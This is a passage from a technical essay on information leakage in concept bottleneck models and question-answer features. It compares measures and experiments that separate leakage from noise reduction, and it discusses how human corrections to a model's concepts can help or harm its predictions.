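Espinosa Zarlenga also asked whether the hybrid used the concepts in the same way as the independent model. Both heads are linear, so one can take the five concepts with the largest weights for each species and count how many the two models share. They shared 4.31 on average. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. Two random choices of five from 22 concepts would share about 1.1.

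This is good evidence that the two heads rank the concepts similarly, but it doesn't measure how much the hybrid relies on them. A few large weights on concepts can matter less than 500 small weights on everything else. The scale of the inputs matters too. A concept probability can change by at most 1, so with a weight of 5 it can move a species' score by at most 5. An unlabelled number that varies by 100 could move the score by 10 with a weight of 0.1, which would be too small to appear in the top five.

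### When the answer and the leak share one number

The hybrid keeps leaked information in separate numbers. Soft answers don't, which makes the defence harder to apply to them.

In an earlier example, the answerer's probability was 0.05 + 0.8*c* + 0.1*z*, where *c* was the true answer and *z* an unrelated label. Suppose the answerer mistakenly gives 0.15, the value for *c* = 0 and *z* = 1, when the true answer is yes. Setting the probability to 1 corrects the answer but erases *z*. Raising it by 0.8, to 0.95, would correct the answer and preserve *z*, but that requires knowing exactly how the probability encodes both.

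The full-intervention loss can't fix this. If the head receives only soft answers, replacing them all with true answers leaves no residual, and the loss can't fall below H(Y|C). Increasing the weight on this loss then only pushes the head towards independent training.

Espinosa Zarlenga's results on animal photographs, using only nine of 85 attributes, fit this account. Joint models with probabilities and no residual, trained with the new loss, were more accurate than independent ones at first. Their accuracy then dropped as simulated human corrections, taken from the true answers, overwrote the leaked information. Hybrid and concept embedding models, which keep leaked information after a correction, responded well to corrections on this dataset and several others. These experiments support adding a separate residual more than they support leaving leakage inside the answers.

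### Correcting only some of the answers

The full-intervention loss covers the case where someone corrects every answer. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when someone corrects only a few, and proves that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee that a correction will help.

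In their proof, the number to predict is Y = C + *b*U, where C is the true answer to the question and U is an unasked property. C and U are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The residual stores whether the *predicted* answer differs from U (1 if so, 0 if not), rather than U itself. The head recovers U by comparing the residual with the answer it receives, which works as long as nobody changes that answer.

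Suppose *b* = 10, the true answer is 1 and U = 0, so the correct prediction is 1. The answerer wrongly gives 0. The residual is 0 because the predicted answer matches U, and the head predicts 0, an error of 1. A person then corrects the answer to 1, but the residual is still 0. The head therefore calculates U as 1, to match the corrected answer, and predicts 11, which increases the error from 1 to 10.

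If the answerer is wrong 1% of the time, correcting every answer raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Yet localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits. The harm grows without bound as *b* increases.

This formalises a limitation that Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged in the position paper, which says that benign leakage alone can't ensure useful interventions because their usefulness also depends on how the head uses its inputs. The counterexample applies to the two conditions but not to the loss, which would penalise this head heavily.

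Verghese and colleagues tested the loss separately on the bird photographs. They built 80 sets of 50 concepts and trained hybrid models with 32 unlabelled numbers on each set, then corrected the answers one by one in 512 random orders. "Harm" means any increase in the label loss compared with making no corrections.

| Training | Change in loss after all 50 corrections | Largest harm along the way | Orders with a harmful step |
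|---|---|---|---|
| Full-intervention loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| Same, plus a penalty for harmful steps | (not compared here) | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

Without either addition, correcting all the answers increased the loss by 0.0198. The extra penalty in the second row applies whenever correcting one more answer makes the prediction worse. Training estimates this penalty from random partial corrections and uses it to adjust the head and the residual but not the concept predictions, so training can't reduce the penalty by changing the model's answers.

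The 91.2% is less alarming than it looks because it counts increases as small as one hundred-millionth. An increase of 0.0054 lowers the probability of the correct species by about half a percent of its value. In the first row, correcting all 50 answers raised that probability by only about 0.2%. The loss made full corrections safe, but in these models it also left them with almost no benefit. One possible reason is that the "true" answers were the crowdworkers' noisy notes on each photograph. Another is that the residual already accounted for most of the prediction.

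Verghese and colleagues attribute the harm to the fact that a correction changes an answer but not the residual computed alongside it, so the head may receive a combination that did not occur in training. They tended to find more harm when the concept set was less complete.

### What good intervention results can show

The disagreement is sharpest over concept embedding models. For each concept, such a model computes two vectors from the image, one for yes and one for no, and mixes them according to the concept's probability. A person who intervenes selects one of the two. Because both vectors come from the image, both can contain information about the species, and that information remains available after the intervention.

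Parisini and colleagues found substantial leakage in concept embedding models at every setting they tried, and they treat leakage as a threat to interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga also describes these models as highly leaky, but uses them in the position paper to argue that a model can leak and still respond well to corrections.

Both claims can be true, and if they are, good results under intervention don't show that a model is free of leakage. An intervention test shows only whether the head reacts properly to a changed answer, and the head may be using other information too. These models respond well largely because training randomly replaces each predicted answer with the true one, a quarter of the time in these experiments. Without this step, interventions had almost no effect on the incomplete bird set and little effect even with all 112 concepts.

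The remaining objection is that a person who reads the answers can't reconstruct a decision that depends on leaked information. Debot and Marra (2025) give an extreme example in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. If one unlabelled number encodes the class and a linear head copies it, anyone can follow the calculation, but the concepts don't affect the decision. They propose scoring models by how often their predictions stay the same when the unlabelled channel is switched off.

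Espinosa Zarlenga has two replies. The first is that critics rarely define interpretability in a testable way, and that the hybrid does well on the measures they do use, such as concept accuracy and the response to interventions. But Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) had already offered a stricter definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. A model is interpretable to a user if the user, reasoning from the same inputs in human terms, always reaches the model's result. To make this practical to check, they require that once the concepts are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the output. A hybrid that gains 26 points from its residual fails that requirement, though it can still be partially interpretable because their definition allows for degrees.

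The other reply is that an incomplete question set never fully explains a decision, even without leakage, so a leaky model gives an equally good partial explanation and is much more accurate. It's true that the 22 answers don't contain enough information to say why a bird is a particular species. But they do explain the independent model's prediction, because anyone with its answers and weights can recompute it, even when it is wrong. To recompute the hybrid's prediction, they would also need 500 unnamed numbers.

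A partial explanation may be enough for someone who mainly wants the right species, but it is less useful to someone checking whether the model relies on the photo's background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can help a model learn such shortcuts and that interventions may fail on unfamiliar kinds of data, but sets both concerns aside as general problems of neural networks.

### Effects on users

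Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept models with 705 people. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other told apart two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, and the model got eight of them right. The models used six concepts and were trained independently, so the study did not test a leaky model.

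| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences among the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. But seeing concepts did help when the model misclassified an email. People who could see the model's concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. A wrong answer about a concept can warn users that the label may be wrong too. If the label depends on leaked information, it may be wrong even when all the displayed concepts are correct, and users would get no such warning. Nobody in the study faced such a case, so how people would respond is unknown.

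About a third of the people in the study who could change the concepts never did. On average, people changed 0.7 of the six concepts per email and 1.0 per sparrow. They changed 33% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones for the sparrows, and 22% of wrong answers and 9% of right ones for the emails. Real interventions are therefore mostly partial and sometimes mistaken, unlike the complete and correct ones in the full-intervention loss.

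The sparrows were the only case in which people were more accurate when they changed concepts. They were right on 88% of the items on which they made a change and 79% of the others. Some of that difference may reflect who chose to make changes, or on which birds. The sparrows' features were also easier to see than properties such as an email's "operational tone". Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts should be as objective as possible, which is hard to reconcile with answers that also carry unrelated information.

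### Building a predictor or measuring a question set

Espinosa Zarlenga judges models by whether they predict labels and concepts accurately and improve when people correct them. Those are sensible aims for a tool that identifies birds or reads x-rays. But question-answer features are often used to find out how much a set of questions captures, as when Benara and colleagues predict brain activity from 29 questions.

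For this purpose, even benign leakage is a problem. The total information about the label in the answers and the residual is

I(Y;C,R) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;R|C)

Sufficiency makes the last term equal to I(Y;X|C). If the input also determines the true answers, the sum is I(Y;X), all the information the input contains about the label, and does not depend on the question set. In the example with four species, a model with a sufficient residual has both bits whether the question is about the crest, the bill or the photographer's name. The accuracy of such a model would therefore give no basis for choosing one question set over another.

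The models that Verghese and colleagues trained come close to this. To measure how incomplete each set of 50 concepts was, they gave a linear classifier the true answers alone and compared its loss with that of a classifier that used only each species' frequency. The first classifier's loss was 60% to 86% of the second's, so the sets differed considerably and all left much unexplained. Yet the hybrid models averaged about 78% accuracy, and differences in incompleteness accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy among them.

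A model with a separate residual can serve both purposes if its builders also report how well a head does with the answers alone. Soft answers have no separate residual to leave out. A regression that uses them may predict brain activity better and be the right choice for that task, but we can't attribute its score to the questions without measuring how much of it comes from their true answers.

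## What should count as leakage

To work out how much of a regression's score comes from the true answers, we need a rule for separating leakage from everything else a soft answer contributes. Some published rules measure what the soft answer adds once the true answer is known, and others measure what it adds when only the hard answer is known. The same feature can have no leakage under one rule and a lot under the other. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the conventional view of leakage "ill-posed", which is a fair criticism of how leakage is defined.

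### Holding the true answer or the hard answer fixed

As before, T is the true answer to a question, P the answerer's probability of yes, H the hard answer and Y the label. I(Y;P|T) is the average number of bits that P adds about Y for someone who already knows T. I(Y;P|H) is the number of bits that P adds for someone who knows only the rounded answer. Three small cases show how far apart they can be:

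| Case | Bits P adds to the true answer | Bits P adds to the hard answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy answerer, label equal to the true answer | 0 | 0.091 |
| Accurate answerer with a signal hidden in its decimals | 1 | 1 |
| Answerer that responds to the wrong property | 1 | 0 |

The calibrated answerer in the top row gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Its soft answers carry 0.091 bits more information about the label than its hard ones, but those bits shouldn't count as leakage, because this answerer has nothing to leak. In the middle row, where the decimals encode an unrelated coin toss, both measures detect the whole bit.

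For the bottom row, suppose the question is whether a text is about mathematics research. None of the texts are, but half are quantitative, and the label records which ones. The answerer gives a probability of 1 to every quantitative text and 0 to the rest. These probabilities are identical to its hard answers, so they add no information about the label beyond those answers. They do add one bit beyond the true answer, which is always no.

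The top and bottom rows illustrate a general rule. Since H is a rounded copy of P,

I(Y;P|H) = I(Y;P) − I(Y;H)

The right-hand side is everything a head could gain from keeping the soft answer, whatever the source. Defining leakage as this quantity rules out noise reduction as a source of the gain in advance, and misses any unasked information that survives rounding. I(Y;P|T) has neither problem, and it matches the idea of leakage as label information that the true answers lack. *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) instead measures how much irrelevant concepts contribute to a model's decisions.

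### A decision tree that conditions on both

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) defines leakage as unintended information in soft concepts that is used to predict the label but is missing from the hard concepts. "Hard concepts" could mean the annotators' answers or the model's rounded ones. The paper's method uses the annotators' answers in training and the model's predictions at test time.

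The method first trains a decision tree to predict the label from the annotated answers alone. Each leaf of this main tree holds a group of training examples that share the same answers to the questions on the path to it. A smaller tree then tries to split each group further, using the answerer's probabilities for those same questions. Both trees have the same minimum group size, so if the smaller tree can split a group that the main tree could not, the probabilities must have made the split possible.

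The leakage of each new division is its information gain, which is the uncertainty about the label in the group minus the average uncertainty in the two parts. For example, a group of 50 sixes and 50 nines has one bit of uncertainty. If a probability threshold divides it into one part with 40 sixes and 10 nines and another with 10 sixes and 40 nines, each part has 0.72 bits, so the gain is 0.28 bits.

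Because every training example in a group has the same true answers on the path, this gain approximates I(Y;P|T). New examples have no annotated answers, so the method sends them down the main tree using the answerer's predictions, and some end up in the wrong group. Suppose that, in the group of birds whose recorded breast pattern is solid, a smaller tree learned that a probability below 0.7 points to one species. For a new bird, a low probability might mean that the breast isn't solid and the bird belongs in another group. The gain, in bits, therefore measures leakage in the training data, while a change in test accuracy also reflects the answerer's mistakes.

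Ragkousis and Parbhoo demonstrated the method on handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s, with length, thickness and width as concepts. The main tree had 15 leaves. With sequential training, the probabilities could divide three of them further. The largest gain, 0.230 bits, came from dividing one leaf by the probability that the digit's length was "large", which raised accuracy in that leaf from 45% to 58%. With joint training, the probabilities divided six leaves, and the same leaf gained 0.968 bits and reached 81% accuracy. On bird photographs, the total gain fell as they added more groups of concepts, as one would expect if leakage makes up for missing concepts.

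The result also depends on the minimum group size. Ragkousis and Parbhoo predicted whether intensive-care patients would survive, using scores for six organ systems, each grouped into normal, moderate and severe. With groups of at least 150, the method found leakage among patients with moderate kidney problems, who were more likely to live if the answerer was over 80% confident in "moderate". With groups of at least 70, the main tree could split the same patients by the condition of their heart and circulation, and the leaky split disappeared. With groups of at least 30, leakage returned in a strange form, with patients more likely to live if the answerer was highly confident that their kidney condition was severe. Ragkousis and Parbhoo take rules like this as a sign of noisy annotations.

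The answerer was the same each time, so the tree measures how much leakage a particular head uses, not how much the answers contain. Information gain can also overstate leakage when groups are very small. For the bird photographs, the minimum group size was one example, so even random decimals could separate the training examples. Recomputing information gain on new data would avoid this.

### The most that true answers allow

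The strongest evidence of leakage in earlier experiments was that soft answers sometimes predicted the label better than true answers did. This is conclusive because, without leakage, soft answers can't beat the best possible use of the true answers, in either accuracy or information. No leakage means that the soft answers depend on the label only through the true answers. In that case, someone who knew only the true answers could generate substitute soft answers by drawing at random from those the answerer gives to inputs with the same true answers. The substitutes would have the same relationship to the label as the real soft answers, so any head would do equally well with them.

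An equation shows what happens in other cases. The information that T and P together provide about Y is the same whichever of them one learns first:

I(Y;T) + I(Y;P|T) = I(Y;P) + I(Y;T|P)

Rearranging gives

I(Y;P) − I(Y;T) = I(Y;P|T) − I(Y;T|P)

The left side is the soft answer's lead over the true answer. The right side is leakage minus loss, where loss is the label information in the true answer that the soft answer doesn't convey. If the lead is positive, leakage must be at least that large. A negative lead means that the loss is larger than the leakage, which may still be above zero.

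The soft answers outperformed the true values in the experiment with absent 4s and 5s, which proves leakage. With all ten knee findings, the true values did better, which is compatible with either no leakage or a good deal of it.

The same equation holds for a whole list of questions if T and P stand for all the answers at once. But comparing the soft answers with the true ones is fair only if the head makes full use of the true answers. Suppose the label is yes when exactly one of two properties is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear classifier given the two true answers can be right at most 75% of the time, because no straight line separates the labels. If the answerer's output for one property already reflected the combination, the same classifier could be right every time. The soft answers would then give higher accuracy even though the true answers together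 determine the label. A researcher who wants to claim leakage from the list as a whole should therefore also try a flexible head on the true answers.

### Scores that compare soft and true answers

Parisini and colleagues build two leakage scores from comparisons of this kind. At their core are these differences, where *i* and *j* are two of the questions:

- Concepts-task leakage: I(Pᵢ;Y) − I(Tᵢ;Y)
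- Interconcept leakage: I(Pᵢ;Pⱼ) − I(Tᵢ;Tⱼ)

The concepts-task score measures how much more information the soft answer to a single question contains about the task label than the true answer does. The interconcept score measures how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than their true values do. A model's overall scores are the average of the first over all concepts and of the second over all pairs of concepts.

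Whether interconcept leakage adds information depends on how many of the true answers are already known. Suppose the soft answer about a bird's crest also reveals the shape of its bill. This is new information to someone who knows only whether the bird has a crest, so it counts as leakage. If the list of questions also includes one about the bill, someone who knows both true answers learns nothing new. The leak then doesn't distort a measurement of how much the whole list can predict, but it still misleads anyone who reads the weight on "crest" as being only about crests.

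Parisini and colleagues compared the scores with how badly models responded to interventions. The correlation with the concepts-task score was between 0.54 and 0.84 in six synthetic settings, 0.72 for the bird photographs, and 0.49 for HAM10K, a collection of skin-lesion images. The scores also outperformed existing alternatives. These results make the scores useful as warnings that interventions may fail. They are weaker evidence that the scores measure the amount of leakage, because interventions can fail for other reasons, and concept embedding models respond well to interventions while leaking heavily.

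The concepts-task score can give the wrong amount of leakage because, by the equation for the soft answer's lead, it equals leakage minus loss. Noise in the answers can therefore hide leakage completely. Suppose the label is one of the four equally common species that differ in crest and bill, which is worth two bits, and the only question is about the crest. The answerer gives 0.6 to every bird with a hooked bill and 0.4 to every other bird, regardless of crest. The soft answer and the true answer each carry one bit about the species, so the score is 0. Yet the feature called "crest" contains only information about the bill, so one bit has leaked and one bit about the crest has been lost.

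If the soft answer still revealed the bill exactly but also identified the crest correctly 90% of the time, the loss would shrink to 0.47 bits and the score would rise to 0.53, although the leakage would still be one bit. A more accurate answerer can therefore appear to leak more than a less accurate one that leaks the same amount.

When the difference is negative, Parisini and colleagues set the score to zero and treat this as a sign of poor concept learning. This is reasonable, since the loss must then be larger than the leakage, but a poorly learned concept can also leak. Reporting concept accuracy next to the score would help. In the example with a score of 0, it would show that the hard answers are right only half the time.

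A low score can also reflect a model that bypasses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* is a synthetic benchmark in which models tell two types of fictional robot apart by their body parts. *Measuring What Matters* reports the two scores for one training run of each of four models:

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
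| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM, which trains concept and label prediction together | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Before any intervention, ECBM predicts the robot's type directly from the image. Its concept values contain little extra information because this prediction doesn't depend on them, which makes ECBM look almost free of leakage.

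The same benchmark includes a test that instead holds the hard answer fixed by rounding some of a model's outputs to yes or no. Any drop in accuracy counts as a sign of leakage. With concepts written by a language model, a concept bottleneck model lost 7.8 percentage points on the affected robots, as much as when it received the true answers. The test can't separate leakage from useful confidence, because rounding removes both. It also replaces each score with an extreme value from the training data, which could hurt a head trained on less extreme scores. The equal loss with true answers suggests that the model relied on something other than the concepts, but the replacement itself may have caused part of the drop.

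### Estimating leakage from data

One can calculate I(Y;P|T) exactly in invented examples. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate it from data by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts. Each classifier's average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, estimates how much uncertainty about the label remains given its inputs. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's loss minus the second's.

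An imperfect classifier's expected loss is higher than the real uncertainty, so subtracting one classifier's loss from another's can give an estimate that is too low or too high. Suppose the uncertainty is 0.50 bits given the true concepts alone and 0.45 bits given the predicted ones as well, so that 0.05 bits leak. If the two losses are too high by 0.02 and 0.10 bits, the estimate is 0.52 − 0.55 = −0.03 bits, even though a quantity of information can't be negative. The classifier with more inputs can have the larger error because it has more opportunities to overfit. If the classifier given only the true concepts has the larger error, the estimate includes leakage that doesn't exist.

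Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data where they controlled the amount of leakage. They used five labels, 50 or 200 concepts, and between 500 and 10,000 examples, with 30 levels of leakage in each configuration. They also recalibrated the classifiers, since log loss penalizes overconfidence. The estimates fell as the leakage fell in almost every configuration, but their quality depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates that hardly changed with the amount of leakage, especially with few examples or a lot of noise. In a further test with jointly trained concept bottleneck models, estimated leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss increased.

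These tests check whether the estimates move in the right direction, not whether they give the right number of bits. Comparing two models is therefore safer than stating that one of them leaks 0.1 bits.

Parisini and colleagues use a different estimator of mutual information, KSG, which is based on the distances between neighbouring data points. Its bias grows with the number of dimensions, which is a practical reason to score concepts one or two at a time. They also found that a head of the wrong form raises the leakage scores. This is probably because joint training pushes the answerer to do the part of the calculation that the head can't.

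The number of leaked bits also depends on how much label information the questions leave out. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the leakage by I(Y;X|T), the label information in the input X that the true answers T lack. If the questions leave out two bits and the soft answers leak half a bit, a quarter of the missing information has leaked. Estimating this ratio requires a third classifier that also takes the input, which adds another source of error.

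For text features, the hardest part of measuring leakage is obtaining the true answers. Someone would have to answer every question about a sample of snippets. Grouping the snippets by their answers would not be enough, because even QA-Emb's 29 questions allow more than 500 million combinations of yes and no, and few snippets would share one. The leakage estimate would therefore depend on a classifier or regression to generalize across combinations.

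Synthetic benchmarks avoid this problem. *Measuring What Matters* generates its images from 7,680 possible robots, using a known rule that links body parts to the robot's type. A researcher can therefore calculate exactly how much the true answers reveal about the type. Lowering the image resolution makes some parts harder to detect without changing the rule, so a researcher could check how a leakage score changes when only the noise does. At the resolution used for the main tests, the detectors do no better than chance on whether a robot has knees. Any information about the type in the "knees" output must therefore come from the rest of the image.

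### When doubt predicts the label

Even with perfect estimates, people could disagree about cases in which the answerer's uncertainty is itself informative. Suppose two hospitals contribute equal numbers of knee scans, and half of the scans from each show bone spurs. The first hospital's scans are sharp, and the answerer gives spurs a probability of 1 or 0 and is always right. The second's are blurred, and the answerer gives 0.8 or 0.2, with perfect calibration. The label is whether the patient later needs surgery, as 30% of patients do at the first hospital and 70% at the second, whether or not they have spurs.

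The true answers contain no information about surgery, but the soft answers show which hospital the scan came from, which gives 0.12 bits of information about surgery. I(Y;P|T) counts all 0.12 bits as leakage, and in this case so does I(Y;P|H).

The argument against calling it leakage is that the answerer's probabilities express only justified uncertainty about bone spurs. A radiologist who reported that a scan was too blurred to read would be answering the question honestly. Ragkousis and Parbhoo partly share this view. They calibrate the probabilities of sequential models because rules about genuine confidence can make sense to people, though they still count those rules as leakage.

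But calibration describes how P relates to the true answer, not what P reveals about the label, which is what matters for leakage. If the second hospital bought a better scanner, the answers about bone spurs would become perfect and the prediction of surgery would get worse. This couldn't happen if noise reduction were the only source of the gain, because perfect answers would then predict at least as well as uncertain ones. The extra information in P should count as leakage for someone who reads the feature as a statement about bone spurs. Someone who only wants to predict surgery may be glad to have it as long as the scanner stays the same.

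We can separate this kind of leakage from others by also holding image quality fixed. In the example, P adds nothing once we know the true answer and whether the scan is blurred, so all the leakage comes from the blur. If some leakage remained, the answerer would be picking up something besides the blur.

The form of the soft answer affects whether a head can use the answerer's uncertainty. In this example, a linear head on the probabilities would miss the signal because their average is 0.5 at both hospitals. Calibrated probabilities always have equal averages if bone spurs are equally common at both hospitals, but the average logits can still differ. If only 10% of patients had spurs, the answerer might give 0.1 to every blurred scan and either 0.99 or 0.01 to the sharp ones. The average logit would then be about −2.2 for the blurred scans and −3.8 for the sharp ones, and a linear head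 could use that difference.

### When the recorded answers are too coarse

The opposite problem arises when the recorded answer leaves out part of what the question asks, as when a yes/no record of sadness omits its degree. If the degree can be 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, all equally common, and the label equals the degree, then a perfectly accurate soft answer provides two bits of information about the label, while the yes/no record provides only one. When leakage is measured by I(Y;P|T), the one-bit difference counts as leakage.

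Ragkousis and Parbhoo's best example of leakage may be a case of this. Their main tree couldn't separate red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones using the recorded answers. The smaller tree separated them by the probability of a solid breast pattern, which was usually higher for the red-headed species. The researchers checked the photographs and found that red-headed woodpeckers have a plain white breast, while red-bellied ones often show orange dots. The recorded answers couldn't reflect this because they were the same for every bird of a species. The "leaked" information seems to be about the breast pattern, which the probabilities may have described better than the records did.

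The same doubt applies to the digits. Their largest leak came from the probability that a digit's length was "large", a category that covers a third of the range of lengths. Within that category, a higher probability may just mean a longer digit. The dataset contains the exact measurements, so one could hold the measured length fixed and see how much of the 0.230 bits remained. The kidney scores are also coarse. "Moderate" combines two of the original grades, and the answerer's confidence could help to tell them apart.

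Careless annotation has a similar effect. Suppose the label is the real answer to a yes/no question, the recorded answers are right 80% of the time, the answerer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. There is nothing extra to leak, because the label is exactly what the question asks for. Yet the answerer's output provides 0.53 bits about the label, compared with 0.28 from the recorded answer, and it adds 0.36 bits for someone who has only the recorded answer. Soft answers that predict the label better than the recorded answers therefore prove leakage only if the records are reliable and as detailed as the question requires.

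The obvious remedy is to replace yes/no records with finer ones, such as measured lengths, severity grades or the share of several annotators who said yes. The right level of detail depends on how the question is worded. A text can be more or less sad, so the answer to "Is this text sad?" should reflect degrees, but if a colloquial tone raises the probability of dialogue, that is still leakage under any reasonable record.

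Finer human judgements can introduce the opposite error. If annotators rate a text as sadder because it is about a funeral, their ratings also contain information about the topic, and holding them fixed would hide the same leak in the answerer. Where both detailed ratings and yes/no records exist, it is worth calculating leakage with each. Information that remains after holding the detailed ratings fixed is hard to explain as differences in degree. Information that appears only with the yes/no records could reflect either legitimate differences in degree or a bias that the annotators share with the model.

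## Experiments that tell noise reduction from leakage

When soft answers beat hard ones, a researcher can look for the reason by changing the questions or the answerer and measuring the gap again. Most such changes should affect the gap differently depending on whether noise reduction or leakage causes it. But almost every test can point to the wrong explanation, usually for reasons the researcher can work out beforehand.

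### Averaging hard answers under dropout

In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues looked for a soft answer that keeps the answerer's uncertainty without the leaked information. They used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network. They left dropout on after training, when it is normally turned off, and ran the answerer repeatedly on each input. They then converted each output to 1 for yes or 0 for no and averaged the results. If an input is near the boundary between yes and no, its answer changes as different units drop out, so its average lies between 0 and 1. An input far from the boundary gets the same answer every time, so its average doesn't depend on how far away it is.

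The table gives the accuracy of the label predictions on four of their six datasets.

| Dataset | Soft answers | Hard answers | Averaged hard answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept irrelevant to the label | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Odd or even digits, without the two digits asked about | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Uncertainty reveals the label, heavy overlap | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |
| Uncertainty reveals the label, slight overlap | 99.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |

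In the first two datasets, the true answers don't help predict the label, and averaging removes all of the soft answers' advantage. In the third, the yes and no examples overlap for one label and are separated for the other. Doubt about the concept therefore reveals the label, and averaging keeps about nine tenths of the soft answers' advantage. Lockhart and colleagues concluded that their method removes leakage but preserves useful uncertainty.

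The fourth dataset was also meant to reward uncertainty, but averaging recovered only about a fifth of the advantage. A simple model suggests why. If dropout makes the logit vary normally around *m* with standard deviation *s*, the share of yes answers is Φ(*m*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *s* = 1, a logit of 0.5 gives 0.69, while logits of 4 and 6 both give more than 0.9999. The average therefore varies noticeably with distance from the boundary only for inputs close to it. Averaging loses uncertainty that doesn't make the answer change under dropout, but it can preserve leakage near the boundary.

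None of these datasets tests noise reduction in the strict sense. In the third, hard answers do little better than guessing, and the true answers would presumably do no better. The 95.2% must then come from information that the true answers lack, as when blurred knee scans reveal the hospital. Dropout separated leakage through doubt from leakage through distance. Testing noise reduction would require a label that depends on the true answer and an answerer that often gets that answer wrong.

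The choice of head could also exaggerate the gap. Lockhart and colleagues predicted each label from the three training examples with the most similar answers. With hard answers to one question, hundreds of examples tie for most similar, so the prediction may depend on an arbitrary three. If 75% of the examples marked yes have the same label, always guessing that label is right 75% of the time, but a vote among three of them chosen at random is right only 67% of the time. This doesn't affect the rows where hard answers carry no information, but it could matter for ordinary question sets.

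### Sampling one model many times

Asking a language model the same question repeatedly and averaging its sampled answers recreates the soft answer. If the model says yes with probability *p*, the average of *n* independent samples has an expected value of *p* and a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). As *n* grows, the average converges to *p* and therefore carries any leaked information that *p* contains.

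In the earlier example of a signal hidden in the decimals, the answerer gives either 0.85 or 0.95 when the true answer is yes. The average of 100 sampled answers estimates these probabilities with standard errors of 0.036 and 0.022, respectively. Thresholding the average at 0.9 would then recover the hidden signal about 95% of the time, even though each sample is only a yes or no.

Dropout differs from repeated sampling because it applies the yes/no threshold to the logit on each run. Logits of 4 and 6 give probabilities of 0.982 and 0.998, so 1,000 samples would contain about 18 noes for the first and two or three for the second. Under the dropout model above, both inputs would almost always get 1,000 yeses. Repeated sampling restores both noise reduction and leakage, so it can't distinguish between them.

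### An example with both effects

A single example makes the other tests easier to compare. Suppose a voxel's response is the sum of two parts, 1 if the text contains dialogue and 1 if its tone is colloquial. Half the texts have each property, and the two properties are unrelated. The only question asked is whether the text contains dialogue. The answerer starts from the noisy but calibrated probabilities used earlier (0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1), then adds 0.05 for colloquial texts and subtracts 0.05 for the rest.

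The shift never moves a probability across 0.5, so it doesn't change the hard answers. A linear regression on the hard answers explains 12.5% of the variance in the response, and one on the soft answers explains 27.7%. Without the shift, the soft answers would explain 17.0%. Noise reduction therefore accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the gain from using soft answers, and the leak about tone accounts for the other 10.7. A researcher who didn't know how the answerer worked would see only the total gain of 15.2 points.

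| Change | If the gain is noise reduction | If the gain is leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Average hard answers under dropout | Some of it returns | It returns only for inputs near the boundary |
| Average many samples from one model | It returns | It returns |
| Ask questions unrelated to the label | Soft answers predict nothing | Soft answers predict the label |
| Train a head on the true answers | It does at least as well as soft answers | It may do worse |
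| Use a more accurate answerer | The gap shrinks towards zero | The gap can remain |
| Add a question about the suspected information | The gap stays similar | The gap shrinks |
| Recalibrate, or round to a few levels | Most of the gap remains | The gap shrinks if the leak uses small differences |
| Give the head another model's answers | Most of the gap remains | The gap shrinks if the models encode the leak differently |
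| Shuffle soft answers among items with the same true answers | The score stays the same | The score usually falls |

### Changing the questions

If the true answer to a question is unrelated to the label, a better estimate of that answer can't improve predictions of the label, so any gain from the soft answer is leakage. The experiments with absent digits and random concepts rely on this. *GlanceNets* (2022) turned the absent-digit experiment into a standard check by training the answerer on real 4s and 5s, then using its outputs for the other digits to predict whether those digits are odd or even. Accuracy above 50% counts as leakage.

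A single irrelevant question is a weak test of leakage. Suppose the answerer in the dialogue example answers an irrelevant question with the same amount of noise and the same shift for tone. That soft answer explains only 1.4% of the variance in the response, which a small study could easily miss. But if the soft answers to 34 irrelevant questions have independent noise and share the shift, their average explains 25%. A researcher should therefore add dozens of such questions, and the same number of random features to another copy of the head to check for overfitting.

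The control can also falsely indicate leakage if a supposedly irrelevant question is relevant in the data. For example, whether a text mentions a kitchen might predict its tone because the storytellers with kitchen scenes speak colloquially. Ruling this out requires human answers to the control questions. Even a true positive shows only that the control questions leak, not how much of the original gain is leakage.

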